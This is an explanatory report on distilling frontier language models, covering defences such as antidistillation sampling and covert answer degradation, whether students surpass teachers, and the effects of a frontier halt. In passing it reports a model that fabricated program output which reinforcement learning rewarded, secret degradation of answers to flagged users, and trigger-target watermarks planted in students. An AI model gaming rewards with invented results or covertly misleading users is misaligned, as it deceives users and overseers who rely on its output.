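A provider can also withhold the most useful training material, the reasoning traces. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series models, and Anthropic adopted the same practice with Claude 4, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

In September Anthropic described a further measure, "preserved thinking", which it introduced with Claude Fable 5.1. A program that holds a conversation with a model normally sends the earlier messages back with each new request. Preserved thinking stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before Claude's reasoning. This is meant to make it harder for distillers to get Claude to reveal reasoning that Anthropic keeps encrypted. Anthropic gives no figures for how well it works.

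Blocking most attempts may not be enough to prevent distillation. The laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests failed with the vast majority of them, but it then used what had worked in a larger campaign. Each time a provider closes one gap, distillers can test thousands of ideas to find another.

Hiding a model's reasoning also makes its answers harder to check. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that a summary of the reasoning can introduce new errors and obscure important steps, which reduces users' trust. Preserved thinking presumably inconveniences some developers too, since they may edit a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as shortening it to save money.

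### Making the text a poor teacher

Even if a provider hides all the reasoning, distillers can still train on the answers. Several research groups have therefore tried to alter the text itself, so that a person can still use it but a student model learns little from it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, express this goal as two conditions:

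(student's accuracy after training on normal text) − (its accuracy after training on altered text) > δ

(teacher's normal accuracy) − (teacher's accuracy with its text altered) ≤ ε

The provider wants δ to be large and ε to be small.

The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which a team led by Yash Savani proposed in 2025. It changes how the teacher picks each token. For every possible next token v, the provider estimates how much training on that token would harm a student. If h(v) is this estimate and z(v) is the teacher's ordinary logit, then in outline

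adjusted logit(v) = z(v) + λ × h(v)

The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it calculates h(v) using a small model of its own, called a proxy student. The number λ sets the strength of the defence, and at λ = 0 the teacher writes normally.

In the earlier example, a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the estimated harms are 0, 1 and 2 and λ is 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.54, 0.25 and 0.21. The teacher now writes its most probable token only about 54% of the time, instead of 70%. Over a trace of thousands of tokens, the less probable choices spoil the text as training data for the student, but they also cause the teacher to make mistakes.

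Libon and colleagues measured this trade-off on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, considering only settings at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of them. Within that range, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% when it cut the teacher's by 20%. That is much better than making the teacher's text more random in the ordinary way, but few customers would pay for a model made 20% less accurate.

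Accuracy scores don't measure all of the damage. One altered trace that Hartman and colleagues reproduce contains the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found traces that switched languages in the middle of an English problem, and others that turned into nonsense before reaching the right answer. The provider also has to run the proxy student while the teacher generates its output, which adds to the cost of every reply.

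Several teams proposed alternatives in 2026 that should do less harm to the teacher. Ma and colleagues let the teacher write normally, then have a second language model rewrite the trace without changing the answer. They had another model propose instructions for the rewriting and scored each by how much it harmed proxy students. In the best results, students' accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more, which would help a provider with large rivals if it also holds for much bigger models. But the teacher's accuracy measures only its final answers, and a reader may find the rewritten explanation much less helpful. The provider also has to pay for the second model, and customers have to wait for the rewrite.

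Hartman and colleagues delete sentences instead. Earlier research had identified "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace. Many of them plan the next step or express doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". To check whether a student picks up the teacher's anchors, the team first ranked the sentences in 128 mathematics traces by how much each model's later reasoning drew on them. The correlation between the teacher's ranking and the student's rose from 0.70 to 0.78 after distillation. The team then removed anchors whose content was redundant and found that several kinds of student learned less. The teacher's answers didn't change, because the sentences are deleted after the teacher has finished.

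This result fits the s1 experiment, in which a model learned from only 1,000 traces to check its work and go back when something failed. Deleting the sentences that show these habits should make the traces less useful as training data. But it also removes the model's explanation of why it changed course, and the gaps become easier to notice as the provider deletes more sentences.

Dao and colleagues build the defence into the teacher in advance. They train a small add-on that corrects the teacher's logits and leave its own parameters unchanged. The provider then uses

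logit = original logit + s × learned correction

and can set s anywhere from 0 (no defence) to 1 (full strength). The proxy student is needed only in training, so replies cost little more than usual. Dao and colleagues report that students imitated the teacher much less successfully, while its accuracy and fluency remained close to normal.

How well these defences perform in tests depends on what the experimenters assume about the distiller. Libon and colleagues found that earlier evaluations nearly all assumed someone who sends each prompt once and trains on the unprocessed reply. A real laboratory can choose how many different prompts to use, how often to repeat each one, and how to process the replies before training. They tested antidistillation sampling against slightly more capable distillers and found that this could reverse the verdict on the defence. They worry that governments and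 companies will rely on defences that have only been tested against weak distillers.

### Altering answers only for suspects

A provider can avoid affecting most customers by altering text only for suspected distillers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended in September 2026. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest reducing the depth of the reasoning, taking a different but correct route to the answer, or varying the style. They advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not the account holder, who could use that information to get around them.

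Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, tested a method close to this advice. They had a teacher answer the same prompts in its normal style and in an unusual one, and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, that represents the style. When a flagged user sends a request, the software changes each activation x in a chosen layer to

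x + α × ‖x‖ × v

where ‖x‖ is the size of x and α sets the strength of the push. This takes little extra computation. One of their four styles makes the teacher digress into an irrelevant problem, and another makes it follow a wrong path before correcting itself. The software switches unpredictably between styles so that the distiller can't easily recognise a pattern.

In the experiments, students learn less from such text, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that the provider has a working detector. The distiller gets unaltered replies to any requests the detector misses, and it could easily miss many when accounts send only a few requests a day. The method is even less useful against a laboratory that buys transcripts from resellers, because many of the replies in them went to users the provider had no reason to flag.

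Mistakes would also be harder to correct than with a ban, because customers who secretly receive worse answers don't know to complain. The threshold for acting therefore matters. The agencies' summary refers to "suspected" distillation, but *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies reserve the measure for "high-confidence" cases. A provider that used the imaginary detector described above and altered answers for every flagged account would mostly be misleading honest customers. SecureWorld adds that heavy users who have read about the advice may now wonder whether their own answers are being degraded.

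Altering replies can also affect other people. If Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and Anthropic altered the replies, those customers would have received the altered text. The alterations may not stay secret either, since the agencies say that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect for signs of countermeasures.

Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code showed Claude Code silently adding descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions. They class this as a defence against distillation.

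### What happens after reinforcement learning

A rival laboratory would normally fine-tune its student model on a teacher's text and then train it with reinforcement learning (RL). *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier studies had measured the student before the RL stage. Anthropic had done the same in its own evaluation. The researchers therefore retested antidistillation sampling with RL added.

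The student was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the teacher was a related model three times the size. The defence lowered the teacher's own score by 10%, 30% and 86% at the three strengths tested. The table gives the student's average score on three mathematics tests.

| Text used for distillation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Normal | 38.0% | 40.6% |
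| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

The defence seemed to work before RL, when the student trained on the 30% text scored more than 7 points below the one trained on normal text, but the gap disappeared after RL. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, and no provider could sell a model that had lost 86% of its own score, as the teacher did at that setting.

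However, this result is less impressive given the first row, where RL without any distillation took the same model to 40.3%. Even normal text from the teacher added only 0.3 points, so the defence had hardly any benefit to remove. The clearest evidence comes from Minerva, one of the three tests, where distillation did help. The student scored 36.9% with RL alone, 39.4% with normal text, and 39.3% and 39.2% with the two milder kinds of altered text, so it kept nearly all of a small gain.

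The researchers then repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which benefits more from distillation. This time, students trained on the 10% and 30% text were still behind after RL. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the alterations may simply have made the teacher worse, but a provider would be satisfied with the result either way. It would object to the damage to its own model, since the defence had no noticeable effect on the Llama student until the teacher had lost at least 10% of its score. The study is therefore better evidence that antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's score too much than that RL always undoes the defence. Trace rewriting and the later methods reportedly lower it much less, so repeating the test on them would be more informative.

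Javaheri and colleagues also found that showing summaries instead of full reasoning, as Claude, GPT and Gemini models do, gave only limited protection. They still see some value in summaries, which make extra work for distillers and can keep a model from revealing passwords it has memorised.

The students trained with RL in this study had at most 3 billion parameters, while a leading laboratory's student might have hundreds of billions. The experiments also covered only mathematics, which suits RL especially well. A defence might last longer in subjects such as law, where a student can't easily correct what it has learned from bad examples.

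### The same text helps a reader and a student

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that no defence that treats each reply separately is likely to prevent distillation. As long as a reply contains the information a person needs, a student model can learn from it, and RL can then make the student more reliable. A mathematician who asks for a proof wants to see every step, as does a distiller, so leaving steps out makes the reply less useful to both. A provider that removes such information risks losing customers to competitors whose models are less protected but more helpful.

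Newer defences try to exploit differences between how people and models learn. Ngo and Chattopadhyay, for example, rely on earlier evidence that much of what a student model gains from a trace comes from its style, so changing the style might harm the student more than the human reader. Javaheri and colleagues are sceptical of methods that depend on subtle features of the wording, because rephrasing the text often removes them.

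The conflict is milder for abilities that few customers need. The safeguards that made Zhipu give up on Fable 5 block many cybersecurity questions, but most customers never ask those, so the restriction is reasonable. Programming is what distillers most want, and a provider couldn't refuse to help with it in general because it is a large part of what customers pay for.

Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend more work on batch-level defences, which judge a set of related requests together. 50,000 requests for proofs on carefully varied subjects reveal far more about the sender than a single request does. Such defences could also catch a laboratory that uses the provider's model to grade its own model's attempts, which altering the explanations would not necessarily prevent. But Javaheri and colleagues think that existing systems probably recognise a campaign only in hindsight, when the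 distiller already has the text. To block it in time, the provider would have to work out which of its many accounts belong together while the requests are still arriving.

Hartman and colleagues propose a method called LADS that avoids part of this problem. It links the random choices a model makes when different accounts send similar prompts. Each user sees a normal reply, but a distiller with a thousand accounts should get less variety than a thousand independent replies would give.

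### Proving it afterwards

A provider that can't prevent distillation may still be able to prove that it happened. Most text watermarks slightly favour certain tokens according to a secret key, and a detector with the key checks whether those tokens appear too often. A student model trained on such text may pick up the same preference. But Ma and colleagues say that most watermarks of this kind have a trade-off between detecting distilled models and wrongly flagging others, which makes it easier for a distiller to deny having used the provider's outputs.

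In one proposed watermark, the model that rewrites the teacher's traces inserts an association between a trigger and a target, both chosen by the provider. The provider later gives the trigger to a suspected student and checks whether it responds with the target. In experiments, a few questions were enough to identify students trained on the marked text, with essentially no false alarms.

Unusual associations can be strong evidence that a model was trained on a provider's outputs. Say the provider planted three unrelated pairs of triggers and targets, and a model not trained on its outputs had a one in a thousand chance of giving each target in response to its trigger. That model would give all three targets by chance about once in a billion tests. It takes a great deal of text to get that kind of certainty from a slight preference for common words.

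A watermark test could strengthen the public case against a distiller, because anyone could repeat it on an open-weight model. Anthropic traced the 2026 campaigns mainly through account and network data that outsiders cannot inspect. The provider would have to reveal the watermark's trigger for others to run the test, though, and could hardly use that trigger again.

The test would not show how the text reached the student model or how much the student gained from it. A lab might have bought the text from a vendor or found it on a web page, in which case it may not have broken a contract or used a false account. Ma and colleagues designed the watermark to leave the student's accuracy unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the gain and is useful only if somebody is able and willing to punish the distiller.

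A watermark also has to survive any changes the distiller makes to the text before training, and Javaheri and colleagues consider watermarks brittle for the same reason as other subtle patterns. The harm to honest users should be small, although they too would receive text containing a meaningless association. Customers who train their own models with the provider's permission might unknowingly pass the association on to those models.

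### Keeping the strongest models off the market

The surest way to keep a model's outputs from distillers is to not sell access to the model to the public. All seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report targeted publicly available models. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected customers can use.

Anthropic may have missed some attempts, but a restricted model is harder to distill. Resellers can't open thousands of accounts for it, and the provider knows who each customer is and roughly what they need. A distiller would have to steal an approved customer's credentials or persuade the customer to help, and a sudden rise in that customer's traffic would stand out. This protection weakens as the provider approves more customers.

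Withholding a model is also the most expensive defence, because the company gives up most of the revenue the model could have earned. Everyone outside the selected group has to use something weaker. Competition limits how long a company can hold a model back, because a rival may start selling one that is equally capable. The company will also want to use its best model to improve the ones it sells. If it does this by distillation, some of the restricted model's ability will end up in a product that distillers can access.

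## Can a student become better than its teacher?

A student can overtake its teacher, but it needs some advantage beyond copying one teacher perfectly. Its developer may train it on only the teacher's correct answers or combine several teachers. The student may have learned more in pretraining than the teacher did, or it may later be trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards success whether or not an answer resembles the teacher's. Researchers have shown that each of these can help, mostly in experiments with small models or on narrow tasks.

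### The argument for a ceiling

A student that reproduces its teacher's probabilities exactly gives each answer as often as the teacher does, mistakes included, so it gets the same score. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) accept that in principle, with unlimited data, simple imitation should be perfect and bring no gain, even for a student much more capable than its teacher.

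Adding teachers doesn't help if the student just imitates the mixture, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved. A student that learns equally from k teachers ends up with the average of their probabilities. If R₁ to Rₖ are the teachers' scores, then

student's score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the highest of the teachers' scores

With teachers that score 50%, 60% and 70%, the student scores 60%, so its developer would have done better to copy only the best teacher.

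The proof assumes that the student trains on everything the teachers write, that the teachers all answer the same mix of questions, and that the student brings no knowledge or limitations of its own. It also assumes that the student is trained only to imitate the teachers and samples its answers from exactly the probabilities it has learned. In practice, at least one of these assumptions usually fails.

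### Filtering and voting

If a teacher gets any given question right 60% of the time, a distiller who asks each question five times and can check the answers will have at least one correct answer to 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, of the questions. By discarding the wrong answers, the distiller creates training data that is more accurate than the teacher. The improvement comes from the checker, which provides information the teacher lacks. The student won't score 99% on new questions, because it has to answer those without the checker. Filtering can also let through bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. In the OpenThoughts project, filtering helped a large student but not a small one.

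If nobody can check the answers, the distiller can keep the most common one. Suppose there is only one possible wrong answer and the teacher's errors are independent of one another. The chance that at least three of five answers are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways in which exactly three and exactly four of the five answers, respectively, can be right. A student that imitates the majority answers therefore copies a source that is right 68% of the time. With 25 answers per question, the figure is about 85%.

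Voting works much less well when the errors are not independent. Suppose the teacher is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the harder half. Its average is still 60%, but a majority of five is right only 63% of the time. With very many votes, accuracy falls to 50%, because the most common answer to every hard question is wrong. Voting removes occasional errors, but if the teacher usually gets a question wrong, the majority of many votes will almost always be wrong too. We should expect such repeated errors when all the votes come from one model, because the same parameters produce every answer.

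Lowering the student's temperature has a similar effect to voting. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one 60% of the time, lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that to 69%. The teacher's owner can do the same with the teacher, so a student that gets ahead only in this way has beaten the teacher's ordinary answers but not the best the teacher can do.

### Learning from many weaker experts

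Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only at very low temperatures, when they almost always chose the most likely move. A weak player often plays sensibly until a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the most popular move is often better than a typical player's move. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

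A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a better player who makes random mistakes, whereas players rated 1500 share more of their errors. In the positions they could compare, the data with the higher rating limit was indeed less varied. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

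Experts can also complement one another by knowing different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented many facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts true and false beliefs about them, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. It can do this because the about 20 experts who know a fact all agree, while the others' errors are scattered over many answers.

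Even when most of its teachers share a misconception, a student can do better than any one of them if each teacher writes mostly about what it knows. A distiller can arrange this by asking each teacher only about its best subjects. A student may also combine facts from two teachers to answer a question that neither could answer alone.

A distiller gains more from this when the teachers make different errors. In the multi-teacher training set described earlier, at least one teacher was right on 65.7% of the examples, so even choosing the best teacher for every example would have left about a third of them wrong. Leading models were trained on many of the same web pages, and some on one another's text, so their mistakes probably overlap a good deal.

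### A strong student with a weak teacher

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they fine-tuned GPT-4 on the answers of a far weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, and measured

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

The student's best score is what it achieves after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% after training on the teacher's answers, and the student's best is 90%, then the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and its own best.

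On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its weak teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. Changing the training loss to reward GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, raised that to nearly 80%. GPT-4 had probably learned how to do these tasks in pretraining, so the weak model's answers mainly showed it which task to do. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

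The students copied some of the teacher's errors too. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, even within the first pass through the data. The ceiling argument predicts this, since more data makes the imitation more exact. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to the same pattern in larger distillation experiments, where adding more of the teacher's examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports that in simple networks, the student learns the parts of the teacher's output that are about as complex as the true rule, while the more complicated parts hardly affect it.

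Later work improved on the 2023 results, though not reliably. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude searched for better ways to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters using a teacher with 0.5 billion. They raised the share of the gap recovered on chat tasks to 0.97, from the 0.23 that two human researchers had reached at best. The best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, but it did not produce a statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

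A student that is already ahead of its teacher can lose ground by imitating it too closely. *Learning Beyond Full Imitation* (Yuan and Tao, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 and the wrong ones 0.07 and 0.03, while the teacher gives them 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. To match the teacher, the student would have to lower its probability for the correct answer to 0.40. It can instead learn only how the teacher divides probability between the wrong answers, in the ratio 5 to 7. If it also raises the correct answer's probability to about 0.946, that answer loses none of its lead over either wrong one. In tests on classifying images and short texts, this method beat ordinary distillation by less than half a percentage point.

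A company that distils a frontier model usually has the weaker model, so these results matter less to it today. They would matter more if its base model became better than the teacher's, in one subject or in general.

### Rewarding success instead of resemblance

RL doesn't require the model to resemble anything. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known example, because DeepSeek trained it to reason without showing it any worked solutions. Starting from the base model of V3, the company had it attempt each question 16 times and rewarded correct final answers and the right format. Training then strengthened or weakened each attempt according to

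advantage = (reward for the attempt − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

When attempts are scored only on whether the answer is correct, and 4 of the 16 succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success especially strongly. The formula doesn't depend on what another model would have written. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company deliberately left out examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

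R1-Zero learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. Taking a majority vote over its answers raised its final AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score.

R1-Zero's reasoning, however, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, because its rewards covered only tasks that software could check. DeepSeek added R1's other training stages to fix these problems. One change, a reward for keeping to one language, slightly lowered the model's performance.

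### One try or many

Accuracy on a single try doesn't show everything a model could learn to do. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that a model solves a question at least once in k tries. If it succeeds with probability p each time,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

They average this over all the questions in a test, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a test has two questions. Model A always solves one and never the other, so it scores 50% however many tries it gets. Model B solves each question 40% of the time, so its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@10 is above 99%. Model A scores higher on a single try, but model B gives RL correct answers to reinforce on both questions instead of just one.

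Javaheri and colleagues, the Oxford-led team that tested antidistillation sampling, also compared ordinary distillation with RL. They trained students on the same questions with each method and, for the smaller models, with both in sequence. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests for students whose teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Student | Base model | Distillation only | RL only | Distillation, then RL |
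|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Distillation followed by RL beat either method alone. It beat RL alone by only half a point for the two Qwen models, but by more than 6 points for Llama and Gemma.

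Distillation raised pass@k for large k more than RL did, while RL raised single-try accuracy more. Javaheri and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the loss functions. Imitating text trains a student to cover everything the teacher might write, so the student learns to attempt many kinds of solution, including some it often gets wrong. RL requires only one approach that works, so the model concentrates on what already succeeds and may drop the rest. If distillation comes first, RL has more kinds of successful solution to strengthen.

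One specialised mathematics model did better with distillation alone (84.7%) than with RL alone (79.3%). The model often wrote Python programs and made up their output. This often gave the right answer, so RL reinforced the behaviour. The teacher's solutions contained no such programs, so distillation removed it.

DeepSeek also got a different result with small models. Those distilled from R1 did better than the same models trained with RL, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). R1 was a much stronger teacher than the Oxford team's and supplied 800,000 examples, which may account for the difference. Whether distillation or RL works better alone probably depends on the teacher, so the more useful finding is that they work well together.

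The Oxford results don't show a student overtaking its teacher. The smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored just over 40% after both stages. Its teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL, scored 64.6% on the same tests.

### The limits of on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes, seems more restrictive. *Solving Without Stopping* (September 2026) describes distilling Qwen3-8B into three smaller Qwen3 models and compares each student's accuracy with two possible ceilings. The first is the share of problems the student had solved at least once in 32 or 48 tries before distillation, and the second is the teacher's accuracy on a single try. The figures are averages over three mathematics tests.

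| Student | One try, before | Many tries, before | One try, after | Teacher, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, answering directly | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 59.5% |
| 1.7 billion, answering directly | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.6 billion, answering directly | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 59.5% |
| 4 billion, reasoning first | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 85.7% |
| 1.7 billion, reasoning first | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 85.7% |
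| 0.6 billion, reasoning first | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 85.7% |

No student passed either ceiling. Problems that a student had never solved before contributed at most an eighth of its improvement, so distillation mostly helped students solve more often the problems they already solved occasionally. The results with reasoning are the better evidence that a student's earlier reach limits it, because when the two larger students answered directly, their earlier reach was already above the teacher's accuracy. They could not have exceeded that reach without first beating the teacher.

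The method may explain why the students' reach hardly grew. The teacher only scores what the student writes, so it never scores a kind of solution that the student doesn't attempt. Text written by the teacher can contain such solutions, which fits the rise in pass@k that the Oxford team found. The limit therefore matters less to API customers, who usually have to imitate the teacher's text anyway. The limit also isn't absolute. On AIME 2026, the share of problems that the largest student could solve at least once rose from 40% to 70% when it reasoned first.

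The smaller students scored low partly because they didn't end their responses. The teacher gave almost no probability to ending a response that had run on too long, so the students were hardly trained on when to stop. The smallest student often reached the correct value and then continued until it hit the length limit.

Adding rewards can keep a student improving for longer. Wang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation brought quick gains that soon levelled off or reversed, while RL was slower but kept improving the model. Adding the two losses together didn't solve the problem. They then used the reward to judge whether an attempt was good, and the teacher only to identify which tokens in a successful attempt deserved most credit. This raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average score on mathematics tests from 46.3% to 59.0%, 3 points more than on-policy distillation did.

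### A ceiling on imitation or on the imitator

The ceiling argument applies only to what a student can gain by imitation, and its developer can go on training it in other ways. Once a student has learned all it can from Claude's answers, the developer can still train it with RL. The student will probably succeed at more tasks at the start of that training than V3's base model did when DeepSeek began training R1-Zero. How capable it then becomes depends on its base model and on the developer's computing power and supply of tasks with reliable rewards.

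In mathematics and programming, software can often provide those rewards, so the teacher's ability no longer limits the student. In other subjects, another model may have to judge the answers, and its mistakes can hold the student back. DeepSeek didn't use such judges for R1-Zero because a model can learn to exploit their flaws. In R1's last round of RL, DeepSeek used rewards based on preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that more steps could lead the model to exploit flaws in those rewards.

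A judge can be less capable than the model it grades, since recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. But in the OpenAI experiments, weak supervision worked worst on the task of predicting people's preferences. Distilled models are therefore likely to overtake their teachers first in subjects where software can check the answers, and to depend on them longest in fields such as law and creative writing.

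## If the strongest models were frozen, how far could distillers still go?

If a halt stopped only the leading companies, their rivals could probably close most of the remaining gap by distillation in about a year. Whether they then stopped advancing would depend on how fast they could improve their models without a stronger teacher. No halt can take back the open-weight models and stored transcripts that distillers already have. A limit on everyone's training compute would hold rivals back more, but the most detailed proposal for such a limit has no rule against distillation.

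### Four kinds of halt

A halt could take at least four forms. The mildest would ban companies from training anything stronger than the best existing models but let them keep selling those. Governments could also order companies to withdraw the strongest models from customers, limit the compute anyone may use for training, or have the strongest models' weights deleted.

| Halt | Strongest models through an API | Stored transcripts | Open-weight models | The distiller's own models |
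|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new frontier training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access withdrawn as well | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cap on everyone's training compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with limits on further training |
| Strongest weights deleted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they are among those deleted |

If every follower obeyed a ban on stronger models, distillation could not take anyone past the frontier. The difficulty is developers who stay outside the agreement or break it. A limit on capability is also hard to enforce in advance, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

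The mildest halt would make distillation easier in one respect, because the model being distilled would not go out of date. Today providers keep releasing newer models, so they gain something by delaying a distiller for a few months. Under the halt, a distiller could collect the same model's answers for years, try again after every ban, and train several generations of student models on those answers. Defences that only slow distillation would therefore lose much of their value.

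### What distillers would have left

Stored transcripts are the hardest source to remove. At about 4 bytes per token, 400 billion tokens take up 1.6 terabytes and fit on one portable drive. A laboratory can reuse the text whenever it has a better base model, and the new student may learn more from it than the old one did. But stored text can't provide answers to new questions, grades for the student's attempts or ways to fix weaknesses that the laboratory discovers later. Even a large stock of it is therefore less useful for training than a model that is still running, and its usefulness falls once the student has learned most of what it contains.

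Open-weight models can do all of this, and they even allow on-policy distillation. They trail the best closed models by about half a year, or about 7 points at the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Withdrawing every closed model would therefore lower the best available teacher's score by only about 7 points.

How much this helps depends on who is distilling. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the laboratories that made them would have only teachers roughly as good as their own models. They could still learn from one another's strengths, as in the experiments that combined several teachers. A company or government far behind the frontier could gain much more, because it could start with a student model that someone else had already brought within half a year of the leaders.

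A developer's own models are the only teachers on the list that could keep improving. DeepSeek, for example, used R1-Zero's reasoning traces to help train R1. In such a cycle, reinforcement learning (RL) produces the new ability and distillation passes it to the next model. If a halt left followers free to run RL, they could therefore still produce better teachers.

### The suspension of Fable 5

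The closest event so far to a halt that also withdrew access lasted less than three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both, after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities.

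The order barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and customers got Fable back the next day, after 18 days without it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Some American organisations had regained Mythos a few days earlier.

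The episode shows that a government can take a leading model off the market worldwide within hours. It also suggests that a ban aimed at one country's distillers is hard to apply to them alone. But Anthropic couldn't take back the answers Fable had already given. The dates of the episode also confirm that Moonshot could have used Fable only briefly before releasing Kimi K3.

The suspension is much weaker evidence about what distillers would do in a long halt. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company's other models would stay available to customers, so a distiller could switch to Opus. Most of the traffic that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude went to Opus anyway. Other companies' models also stayed on sale, and nobody had to stop training.

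Even if every distiller had stopped for those 18 days, the effect would have been too small to see. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about 0.7 points in 18 days, and the 90% range for K3's preliminary score was more than 4 points wide. Daily counts of traffic from suspected distillers would be more informative, because they could show whether distillers switched to Opus, sent fewer requests or waited for Fable to return. Anthropic has published totals for longer periods, but neither of its posts on the suspension discusses distillers.

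For at least one task, a distiller who lost access to Fable could have used a weaker teacher instead. When Anthropic gave other models the task that had worried the government, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. However, Anthropic describes the task as routine defensive work that didn't draw on Fable's special hacking abilities, so the result doesn't apply to tasks on which Fable was ahead.

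### A simple model of catching up

A follower's progress has two sources. It learns from a better teacher, and it makes its own improvements through research, RL and larger training runs. Suppose it learns faster from a teacher when the gap between them is wide, and that its own work adds a steady amount. Then

yearly gain = k × (T − S) + r

T is the teacher's score, S is the student's score, k is how quickly learning from the teacher closes the gap between them, and r is how much the student would gain each year without a teacher. Once the student matches the teacher's score, the first term is zero and the student improves only by r each year.

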